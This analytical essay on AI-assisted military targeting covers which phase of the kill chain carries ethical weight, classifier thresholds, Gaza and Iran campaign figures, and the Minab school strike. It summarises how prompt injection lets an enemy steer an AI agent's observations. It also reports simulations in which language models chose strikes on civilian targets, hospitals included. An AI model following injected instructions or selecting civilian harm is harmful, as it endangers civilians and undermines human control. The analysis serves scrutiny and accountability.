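Summers thinks today's procedures can't work at machine speed, and he doesn't want to keep them. He calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the pace often cited for the war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds per decision. That figure probably overstates the time pressure, since 50 teams working in parallel would each have 72 minutes per strike, and staff can prepare many targets before a war begins. Still, he wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must stay human. He would also use AI as a "live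 red team" that challenges every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while the commander is still deciding. He wants investigators to be able to audit the systems, just as they could reconstruct the analysts' assumptions after a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021.

In what Talbert (2026) calls *The Triage Trap*, AI narrows the choices before the commander sees them. A red team might point out a missing option, but if it uses the same data as the targeting software, it may miss the same things. With only the outdated record, it too could have missed the school at Minab. Summers accepts that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and expects that governments will have to trust the technology more than they are now comfortable doing.

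His claim that restraint brings an advantage is plausible but hard to test, because allies leave coalitions for many reasons. The benefits may also take years to appear, whereas a commander who lets a target escape has to explain it the next morning. And if oversight is valued only for its advantages, a government could drop it wherever it had none, such as in a remote war that no ally was watching. Supporters of human judgment would object that the driver of the truck deserves the same care there.

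## Which phase of the loop carries the most ethical weight

An army that can spare only a few minutes of human attention for each strike should use them where a bad choice does the most damage. The four views differ on where that is. Supporters of human judgment would use them when a strike is approved, and supporters of advance decisions would use them on the order that a commander signs beforehand. Critics of speed worry most about how the army understands the enemy, while advocates of speed would reserve people for choosing the mission.

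A step in the loop is an ethically critical point if it meets three tests:

- The choice involves values, so two people who agree on the facts could still choose differently.
- It largely fixes who may come to harm.
- Later steps are unlikely to correct a mistake.

Choosing between two identical missiles meets none of these tests. Most steps meet them to some degree, and that degree can change. An officer with an hour to review a target may catch and correct mistakes she would miss in ten seconds, so an early mistake matters more in a fast loop.

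### A fictional target called Christo

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story, follows one target from the first data to the strike. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, made it with the AI Now Institute, a research group, and published it in July 2026. The events are fictional, but Airwars says advanced armies already use the technology.

An army is watching a town across the border. Its software detects unmarked trucks at a disused community centre, and the army starts tracking every phone that enters the site. One phone sends a text message in a regional dialect that the analyst on duty doesn't speak. The translator is unavailable, so the analyst relies on a machine translation. It contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency procedure.

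Telecom records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A program scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army, and the system classifies anyone with a 7 or more as a member. Christo has a 7. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes two Facebook posts, six calls to enemy soldiers in two weeks and three journeys near an enemy base. Time is short, so the analyst skips the rest and confirms the score.

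Commanders quickly sign off and send a surveillance drone. Its software detects four people loading crates onto trucks at the centre and classifies them as men of military age based on their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the crates are probably linked to recent attacks and urgently recommends a strike.

Airwars wrote the story to show how such systems can fail, so it isn't evidence of how often they do. But the choices are easy to find in it, and people made many of them before they had heard of Christo.

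### Observation: whose data the army keeps

Christo came to the army's attention because someone decided to track every phone at the community centre. A man who left his phone at home would have been harder to find. Deciding whose messages to intercept, and how long to keep them, involves values because it means weighing a whole town's privacy against the chance of finding a few fighters.

Some of the data comes from people who have never been near a war. Clearview AI, an American company that has offered face recognition to Ukraine, claims to have collected 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues note that the legality of this collection is uncertain and the system's reliability unclear. The system could wrongly match a soldier to someone who posted a holiday photo years ago.

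Armies also choose what to look for. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's demonstration of software that combines several sources to check whether civilians are in or beside a proposed target. The same drone video can therefore help an army find fighters or civilians, depending on how it uses the software. A product demonstration doesn't establish how well this works in war, but it does show that searching only for targets is a choice.

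An incident in Syria in 2019 shows how much a correct observation can leave out. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, and most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who said the three had been on their way home from work at an olive press.

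The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake came afterwards, when someone took the vehicle for a threat. Observation still put the three men in danger, because the commander might not have attacked them without the detection.

People can often correct a poor observation by looking again, so observation usually meets the third test less fully than the later phases do.

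### When the enemy controls what the machine sees

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan describe an exception in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025). They write about AI agents that use the web, not about weapons, but build their argument on Boyd's loop.

A fighter pilot could usually trust his observations because physics determines radar returns. An enemy could fool the radar with stealth or jamming, but this was difficult. An AI agent, by contrast, reads web pages and documents that an enemy can write. In an attack called prompt injection, the enemy hides instructions in that material. A language model processes its user's instructions and the enemy's text in the same way, and nothing reliably marks which instructions it should follow, so it may follow the enemy's.

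Schneier and Raghavan conclude that preventing hallucinations isn't enough, because a model can interpret corrupted inputs accurately and reason well from them, yet still reach a result that the enemy chose. Each later phase relies on the one before it, so the corruption passes from observation to action. A faster loop makes this worse because it leaves less time for verification. They argue that a system can have at most two of speed, intelligence and security.

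Christo's army is exposed to a simpler version of the attack because its software reads Telegram and Facebook, where anyone can post. An enemy who wanted to provoke a strike on civilians could park trucks at the community centre and send a false message from a stolen phone. Even with a perfect translation, a careful analyst and an accurate missile, the strike would kill the wrong people. *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) adds that an attacker can flood a target with so much information that it misses what matters.

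Still, corrupted observation misleads the later phases only if there is nothing else to check it against. Suppose an enemy can fool each of two sources 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, he fools both only 1% of the time. A clever enemy will try to fool both together, so a second camera on the same decoy trucks adds little compared with someone who can walk into the building. Observation becomes an ethically critical point when the whole loop depends on one source, or on several that copy one another.

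### Orientation: who counts as a fighter

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) compares two ways of dividing work between a person and a machine. In one, a person identifies a target and a machine tracks it. In the other, a machine finds the target and a person tracks it. The paper considers the first much less fraught. The person does one of the two tasks in both cases, so the number of human tasks is a poor measure of human control, and it matters far more whether the person or the machine decided that something was a target.

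Precise weapons don't reduce the importance of that judgment, because even a missile that always hits its target will hit the wrong man if he is chosen as the target. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* points out that armies can now hit within metres of a chosen point anywhere on the globe but have not solved misidentification.

Classification also involves values because someone must decide what counts as being a fighter. Christo's six calls to enemy soldiers could be those of a comrade, a brother, a doctor or a man who sells them bread. Additional Protocol I protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. When in doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian. Christo's contacts are weak evidence of whether he is fighting. Whoever decided that such contacts should raise his score, and that a seven was enough, made a legal and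 moral judgment.

In *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process* (2023), Nalin, an Italian army officer, and Tripodi, an ethics professor at the US Marine Corps University, consider systems that keep human work in this phase to a minimum. People might only switch the system on or define the parameters that mark someone as a foe, but they would still make one of the most important choices in the phase.

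A classification error can be crude. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, wrote that Israel bombed a Tehran park called Police Park during the 2026 war with Iran. He said the park had nothing to do with the police and that AI appeared to have identified it as a government site. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) quotes him but gives no proof that software chose the target, and a person working from a list of names could have made the same mistake.

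People can catch such errors if they have separate knowledge. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, describes an Israeli case in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Someone noticed that software had translated an Arabic word for something like "payment" as "payload", which had put people on a target list.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) helps explain the difference by distinguishing between judging an AI system and using it as part of the context for judging something else. Whoever caught the "payload" error was judging the translation. Christo's analyst wanted to do the same but couldn't read the original, so the translation became part of the context in which the analyst judged Christo.

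### How a threshold creates a target list

The following figures are invented for illustration. A district has 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters and 99,000 are civilians. A classifier gives everyone a score and nominates those above a threshold. It finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians:

0.90 × 1,000 = 900 correct nominations

0.01 × 99,000 = 990 wrong nominations

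The classifier is right about 98.9% of the district's people, yet 52% of the people it flags are civilians. The district has so many civilians that the 1% wrongly flagged outnumber the 900 fighters the classifier finds. High accuracy is easy to achieve here, since a program that never flagged anyone would be right 99% of the time.

The commander can now move the threshold:

| Threshold | Fighters found | Civilians flagged | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Share wrong |
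|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.2% | 700 | 198 | 22% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| Loose | 97% | 3% | 970 | 2,970 | 75% |

Moving from the strict to the middle threshold finds 200 more fighters but also flags 792 more civilians, about 4 for each extra fighter. Moving from the middle to the loose threshold finds 70 more fighters and flags 1,980 more civilians, about 28 for each extra fighter. Engineering cannot determine which of these trade-offs is worth making.

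At the loose threshold, one in four people on the list is a fighter. But among the 2,050 people whom the loose threshold adds, only 70 (about 3%) are fighters. An officer who knows only the average for the whole list could badly overestimate the case against a man who barely passed.

The same threshold gives a much worse list where fighters are rarer. If only 100 of the 100,000 people were fighters, the middle threshold would produce 90 correct nominations and 999 wrong ones. The share of civilians on the list would rise from 52% to 92% without any change to the software.

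An officer can reject a nomination before anyone is killed. But she reviews only the people on the list, and a commander can lengthen it without learning anything new about anyone. With a cut-off of eight, the army would not have classified Christo as an enemy soldier on that evidence. If it lowered the cut-off to six because it was running out of targets, some of his neighbours would immediately be added to the list.

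### Decision: how much harm is acceptable

Suppose the software is right and Christo is a fighter. The officer still has to decide whether killing him tonight justifies the expected harm to the people around him. She may know something that nobody knew when the army designed the system, for example that a wedding has begun next door.

Her superiors may already have done part of the weighing. American forces have used a "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilians they expect a strike to kill. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites research that found a cut-off of 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and reportedly 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Above the cut-off, the decision went to senior officials, sometimes the defence secretary or the president.

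After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike and up to 500 a day, though the daily limit lasted only a few days, according to a New York Times investigation relayed by Common Dreams. Proportionality doesn't allow a single figure for every target, because 20 deaths might be excessive for a low-ranking fighter even if they weren't for the commander of an army. An officer who expects 15 deaths and sees a limit of 20 may take it as permission and stop considering too early whether the strike is proportionate.

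Software can also hide this choice in a formula. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes two established ways of using human preferences when plans involve several goals. A person can state the weight of each goal beforehand or choose among good options that the software generates.

To see what a weight does, take two invented plans. Striking tonight has a 90% chance of success and would kill an expected 12 civilians. Waiting until morning has a 60% chance and would kill an expected 2. Let V be the number of civilian deaths that someone considers equal in weight to destroying the target. Multiplying V by the chance of success and subtracting the expected deaths gives each plan a score, and tonight's plan wins when

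0.9V − 12 > 0.6V − 2, which means V > 33

The software recommends waiting if a programmer sets V at 30, and striking tonight if he sets it at 40. An officer who sees only the recommendation may not realise that the two plans differ by ten lives. If she sees both plans, she can choose between them herself, though she still depends on the estimates. EGIC's *A Remodelled War at Scale* lists estimating collateral damage among the tasks that armies now automate.

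### What language models choose

Drinkall ran simulations in which language models chose the targets. Each began with an air crisis between six unnamed nations, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and one model controlled all six nations. Over 14 turns, each nation could take three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to attacks. Half of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on civilian targets and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armies.

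He ran 30 simulations with each of three models. The table shows the average number of strikes per simulation and the share of simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target.

| Model | Civilian strikes | Dual-use strikes | Simulations with a civilian strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 17.43 | About 67% |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 16.83 | About 33% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 14.77 | About 17% |

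The plausible ranges for the civilian averages are wide, from 2.03 to 4.91 for LLaMA and from 0.11 to 1.69 for Gemini. The difference between those two models is statistically significant, but GPT-4o's average isn't clearly different from either. The models barely differed on dual-use strikes, and the region had little effect on how often they attacked civilian targets.

Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of deaths, based on three historical attacks on that type of target. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. For the strikes the models chose, the average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A planner that seems restrained early in a crisis may therefore become less restrained as it continues.

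Six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices, so even LLaMA used only about 1.4% of them for civilian strikes. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. Developers have also replaced all three models with newer ones. The experiment is better evidence that models can differ in their tolerance for civilian harm than it is of what any current military system would recommend.

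It does isolate the decide phase unusually well, because the menu described every target correctly. A model that chose the hospital did not do so through misidentification, so better sensors would not have helped. An officer would probably reject a plan to bomb something labelled "hospital". The dual-use strikes would be harder for her to review, because all three models proposed about 15 or more per simulation and she would have to judge the military value and civilian harm of each one.

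### Action: whether anyone can still call it off

Nalin and Tripodi imagine a circling munition sent to destroy a radar station. As it attacks, a family drives past. The munition continues because nobody can recall it. If its final approach takes one minute, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be a kilometre away when the attack begins and beside the radar when the munition hits.

The action phase is the last chance to save someone whom every earlier phase missed. That chance exists only if the weapon can abort its attack and a person or system is watching for a reason to abort. The main moral choice therefore often comes earlier, when a commander chooses the weapon. A missile with a radio link may let an operator abort to spare a family, but an enemy can jam the link. The commander has to decide how much military risk to accept to keep the option of aborting.

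A stop button also has to work quickly. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone was out of human control for only three minutes. The drone capsized a tugboat, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the captain.

### Assessment: what the army learns

Assessment comes too late to help anyone the strike has killed, but it affects who is in danger next. After Barisha, the US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the American public broadcaster, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so for seven years outsiders had no way to ask whether the software had contributed to a mistake.

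Even the military may not know whether AI helped select a particular target. American forces used AI to help select 85 targets in strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024. When Airwars asked about a strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the military replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether that strike's target was one of the 85. A military will struggle to correct its software if it can't tell which deaths the software helped cause.

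Poor records also weaken claims about overall safety. Maven reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased afterward and sees no evidence that the software reduced it. But the number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so the increase may have had other causes. The same secrecy prevents Maven's supporters from showing that it saved lives.

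The most dangerous error is to use the software's own classifications to check whether they were right. Suppose the army attacks everyone on the middle list in the district of 100,000 people. If assessors record each person killed as a fighter because the software classified them as one, the official error rate will be zero instead of 52%. The commander will then have good reason, on paper, to loosen the threshold. If engineers train the next version on those records, they will be training it to classify people like the 990 civilians as fighters.

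### Where most of the weight lies

Military leaders usually point to the decision to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a statement that Democracy Now! broadcast, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He is right that this decision matters, because only approval leads to an attack on someone on the list, and only someone present at the time can respond to the wedding next door. But the person who approves chooses among candidates that others have selected, so she can spare Christo but probably won't ask why the cut-off was seven.

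The best argument for putting the weight on orientation is that all 990 civilians are in danger because a system classified them as fighters. Boyd gave orientation similar importance when describing people, so the weight doesn't come from using a machine. However, a strike can be wrong even when orientation is perfect. A correctly identified fighter may be asleep in a building with 40 other people, and his identity doesn't determine whether their deaths would be excessive.

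The design choices made before the loop begins have the widest reach, and designers have time to think about them. A badly set threshold endangers people throughout the district, while an officer who misjudges a case endangers the people at one address. Drinkall argues that even buying a model is a choice about legal and moral risk, because one model may propose strikes on civilian targets several times as often as another. Nalin and Tripodi want armies to catalogue which systems suit which missions, so that a commander who knowingly picked an unsuitable one could be held responsible.

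*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) explains why good design isn't enough. It accepts that people don't need to decide at every step, but argues that human judgment can be so far removed from the result that it no longer serves its purposes, which include safety, responsibility and dignity. The paper admits that how far is too far is one of the most important questions in the debate. As a partial answer, the wedding suggests that the judgment is too far removed if a fact that would have changed it can appear afterwards without reaching anyone who can act on it.

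Khlaaf sees the problem in the whole chain, because armies connect several imperfect programs and each builds on the output of the last. If five steps in a row are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time. Christo's case is worse than simple accumulation, because the translation "launching soon" both suggested that he was dangerous and started the emergency procedure that cut the review to three minutes. If the translation was wrong, the error weakened the check that might have caught it. Looking at one phase at a time would miss this, but an army with limited attention still has to choose which steps to check most closely.

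Which phase carries the most ethical weight depends on the kind of strike. When an army uses data to pick out individuals, the classification and its threshold meet all three tests most clearly. When it attacks a known headquarters in a crowded street, the target is easy to identify, and most of the weight falls on the decision about civilian harm. When missiles approach a ship at sea, most of the weight falls on the order the captain gave beforehand.

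The answer also depends on how many errors the officer can still correct. Moving from the strict to the middle threshold added 792 wrong nominations. If officers reject 90% of wrong nominations, they approve about 79 of the added ones. If they have so little time that they reject only 10%, they approve about 713. When an army shortens the officer's review, it therefore gives more control over her decision to whoever set the threshold, who may never have heard of Christo.

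## Whether the shortage of time is imposed or chosen

An officer who has ten seconds to review a target often can't tell whether the enemy or her own commanders caused the hurry. Amoroso and colleagues call a shortage of time "inherent" when it comes from the situation, as when a missile is already in flight. They call it "induced" when an army creates it, for example by pressing its officers to keep up with software. Quotas and staff cuts can also create such a shortage.

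The difference matters for blame. If a doctor at a train crash has one minute for each patient and misses an internal injury, few people would blame her. But if a clinic books 60 patients an hour to earn more fees and its doctor misses the same injury, the managers can't use the lack of time as an excuse, because they caused it.

Whether the shortage of time is imposed or chosen also matters legally, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. If any hurry could limit what counts as feasible, a commander could lower the legal standard by setting a faster schedule. It makes more sense to apply the test to the schedule too, and ask whether the commander could have waited or assigned more staff.

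A chosen shortage of time isn't always wrong. A commander may rush an attack to stop the shelling of a town, and that may be a good enough reason. But he has to justify the pace because he chose it, which he wouldn't have to do if an incoming missile had forced him to act quickly.

### Nuclear early warning

A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. In that time a government has to detect the missile, check that the detection is real, reach its leader and decide what to do. The nuclear powers seem to agree that people must make the final decision, but they haven't ruled out AI for detecting launches. Supporters hope that AI will make fewer errors and process sensor data faster, which would give leaders more time to decide.

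Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would gain much time from the software. One wrong alarm could start a nuclear war, so staff would have to check alarms even from very accurate software. They would also want to know why it had raised the alarm, and finding out would take time if its workings were opaque.

How much time leaders gain from the software depends on how much extra checking its alarms need. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff take 8 minutes to recognise a launch and software takes 1, which gives leaders 7 more minutes. If the software's alarm takes 5 minutes longer to check than the staff's, leaders keep 2 of those minutes. If it takes 10 minutes longer, they have 3 minutes less than before.

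Amoroso and colleagues give no measured checking times, so their argument shows only that the gain could disappear. Any alarm requires some of this checking, and an earlier alarm lets staff start it earlier.

They argue more convincingly that good accuracy doesn't make checking unnecessary, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that over 1,000 years there is one real attack and the warning system raises a false alarm every ten years. With 100 false alarms and 1 real one, any given alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If AI prevented nine in ten of the false alarms, 10 would remain, and the chance would rise to 1 in 11, or about 9%. A leader who trusted the improved system without checking would still usually be wrong. But the software would prevent 90 occasions for a disastrous mistake, which is a better reason to use it than the minutes it saves.

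International law gives little guidance for such a mistake. If a state believes in good faith, but wrongly, that it is under attack and responds with force, lawyers call the response "putative" self-defence. They have debated whether an honest error could justify it, but mostly in connection with cyberattacks, and Amoroso and colleagues note that they have hardly explored the nuclear case.

Even the nuclear deadline is partly a choice. Physics determines when the missiles land, but a government doesn't have to respond before then. A country with submarines that would survive an attack can wait to see whether anything explodes. A country that relies on missiles in known silos has more reason to hurry, since it could lose them, but its own earlier decisions put it in that position.

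### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. The computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He thought the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

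Petrov's job was to report attacks, and a launch would have required other people to act on his warning, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war. Faster detection would not have helped him much, because the alarm came promptly and was wrong. He used the available minutes to compare it with other evidence. Better software might have recognised that sunlight had caused the alarm and spared him the decision. But if the system had worked perfectly for 20 years, he might have been less willing to doubt it.

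### The reporting from Gaza

The main public evidence of induced scarcity comes from +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Amoroso and colleagues draw on two of the outlets' investigations into Israeli targeting in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Most of the sources were Israeli intelligence personnel who spoke anonymously.

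According to the first investigation, automation raised target production from 50 a year to 100 a day, about 730 times as many. Amoroso and colleagues attribute these figures to undisclosed sources, but Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had publicly given the same figures before the war. A team still had to review the targets, and one of its members compared the work to a factory. He said there was no time to examine a target in depth and that superiors judged the team by how many targets it produced.

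The second investigation concerned Lavender, the system that scores people on how likely they are to be militants. One source said he typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The investigation also reported that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

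The Israeli military disputed this account in 2024. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be true, because the military described what its rules required and the anonymous sources described what they did. Outsiders can't check either account without the military's records.

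If the 20-second figure is right, the review could have corrected very few of the software's mistakes. A check that someone is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male shopkeeper who had a fighter's old phone number. If most of the wrongly marked people were men, almost all of the 10% would have stayed on the list.

A longer review needn't have required many people. The figure of 100 targets a day is for Gospel, which mainly identifies buildings, so it can't simply be combined with the 20 seconds for Lavender. But at that rate, spending ten minutes on each target would take 16 hours and 40 minutes a day, which two officers on 12-hour shifts could cover. Qualified officers may have been scarce, and Lavender's list may have been much longer, but more reviewers or fewer targets would have given each case more time.

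The targets don't seem to have required such haste either. According to +972, another program, called Where's Daddy, alerted officers when a targeted man had entered his home. A man who comes home for the night will probably still be there in ten minutes. Some targets will leave sooner, and a commander could reasonably treat those cases differently, but such exceptions would not easily explain 20 seconds as a normal practice.

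Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice broke the duty to take precautions. They add that, with a known error rate of 10%, Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it could not lawfully attack. Their first conclusion is sound if the anonymous accounts are accurate. The second needs more argument, because any army that carries out thousands of strikes can be almost certain that some will hit the wrong people, however carefully it works. It is more useful to ask how many of those errors the army could have prevented with reasonable effort. Spending a few more minutes on each target is a small effort when one target in ten is wrong.

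### The campaign against Iran

The war with Iran provides larger, official figures. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, began the campaign on 28 February 2026. Running totals appear in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and two later documents, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). For the first four days, Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* cites a Pentagon total reported by the Financial Times.

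| Period | Targets struck in total | Average per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 4 days | More than 2,000 | About 330 |
| First 13 days | About 6,000 | About 440 |
| To 28 March | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| To 6 April | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

After the first day, the pace fell to less than half, even though the enemy was by then fighting back and moving its forces. The United States also chose the start date, so its planners faced the greatest time pressure when their own side had the most control over the schedule.

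They worked with Palantir's Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes its workflow. A computer-vision program marks a possible target in live video. The user selects it, compares nearby weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all on the same screen. According to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, this used to require eight or nine separate systems.

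CSIS calls the 1,000 strikes of the first day ten times what was possible before Maven. But Katrina Manson, whose book revealed Maven's part in the Barisha attack, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the pace of the first day "doesn't have to be because of AI". A large air force with a long list of prepared targets can strike many of them at once without new software. Admiral Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, did confirm that his forces used AI. He said that it could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days, according to CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*.

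CSIS also thinks that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but it offers no accuracy figures for this. One reason it could be true comes from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led the project in its early years, who said that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

Taken literally, those percentages imply a stark choice between closer review and a faster pace. If a target used to take 100 minutes, staff spent 3 of them on analysis. If software did all the collecting, staff could analyse each target for the full 100 minutes, or keep the 3 minutes and process about 33 times as many targets. A commander who chooses the second option can't blame the software for the shortage of time.

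### The time left for each target

Manson's figures suggest how large the second option has become. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). These figures describe capacity, and CENTCOM never reported strikes at anything like the higher rate. The increase matches an unnamed National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official's claim in Manson's book that language models had made targeting five times as fast. Neither source explains what counts as processing a target.

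Suppose that 20 people review the targets and each works one 12-hour shift a day. The number is an assumption, because the military hasn't published how many people reviewed targets for the Iran campaign. It comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which an assessment that CSIS quotes found that a cell of roughly 20 people with Maven could match one of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Without breaks, the reviewers have

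20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day

At 1,000 targets a day, that is 14.4 minutes for each target. At 5,000 it is 2.9 minutes. If two people had to examine each target together, they would have half as long.

More staff would solve much of this problem. Keeping 14.4 minutes per target at 5,000 targets a day would take 100 reviewers, and a full hour would take about 417. That is a lot of trained people, but far fewer than the 2,000 who worked in the 2003 cell, not all of whom were reviewers. Striking fewer targets would also leave more time for each. At the average rate from 29 March to 6 April, about 220 a day, the same 20 reviewers would have had more than an hour per target.

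The figures are averages of the time available, and people may not use all of it. Manson describes an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. His case doesn't show how common this is, but Oliverio reports that witnesses at the September hearing in Congress had the same worry about human approval. Experiments are the way to find out how far people defer to machines.

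### The school at Minab

The two Tomahawk missiles that hit the school in Minab on the first day of the war killed at least 123 children. Early reports left it unclear whether AI had played any part. Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times, is the fullest account since then and relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

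The original mistake was an old human error. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images showed that walls separated it from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

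Staff entered the site into Maven with this classification, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of this work took several minutes. The officials also said that some people at CENTCOM relied too much on the software and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't explain why people expected this.

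Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data. Both sides have an interest in how the public divides the blame, since officials who stress the software may make their colleagues look less careless, and Palantir has contracts to protect. On the available evidence, the mistake of taking a school for a base was already in the database, so AI did not introduce it. AI seems to have helped carry the mistake into the attack plan, and people who trusted it may have checked less.

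Induced shortages of both time and staff contributed. In the final days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left staff less time to finalise targets. Secretary Hegseth had already cut civilian-harm prevention teams by about 90%, and CENTCOM's own team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, though no rule required them.

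A slower schedule might not have saved the children. The analyst's note had been in the wrong system for about seven years, more than enough time to correct the database. Planners who spent an extra week rereading the database record would still have seen a military site. A New York Times report, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, found that officials had used satellite imagery about seven years old that didn't show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless they used an older or less clear one.

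A reviewer with a recent picture and 14 minutes could plausibly have noticed a football pitch and play markings beside a supposed naval facility. A specialist in civilian harm would have started by mapping where civilians were. But the Los Angeles Times account says it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the site.

A United Nations fact-finding mission judged the attack more harshly in September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, and said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. It said this failure "went beyond negligence". Its report isn't binding, but Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that it could support later cases in international courts.

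The United States hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. In October, unnamed sources said that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the internal report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. People involved said the inquiry had been almost complete for several months, but the Pentagon said it was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the report's release. The report had apparently not been published by early December, so nobody outside the government can yet check what the officials told Bloomberg.

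### Fleeting targets and threatened troops

Defenders of a fast campaign can object that the enemy sets much of the pace. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and could be miles away by the time American radar had located the launch. That experience is a major reason the United States has tried to shorten the kill chain. If a slower decision helps a launcher escape, the delay contributes to any deaths the launcher causes when it fires again.

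General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign had been "dynamic" ones that emerged in real time, according to The Free Press Journal. In a briefing transcribed by Iran Watch, Hegseth spoke of 200 dynamic strikes in a single night and explained that in such a strike, a pilot receives a new target during the flight because of new intelligence.

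That is a substantial part of the campaign, but about 69% of the targets weren't dynamic. The dynamic share also overstates how many targets were about to disappear. On Hegseth's definition, a newly found target is dynamic if the pilot learns of it in the air, and his examples include a new location as well as a new launcher. The category can therefore include fixed targets, such as a bunker, that would still be there an hour later.

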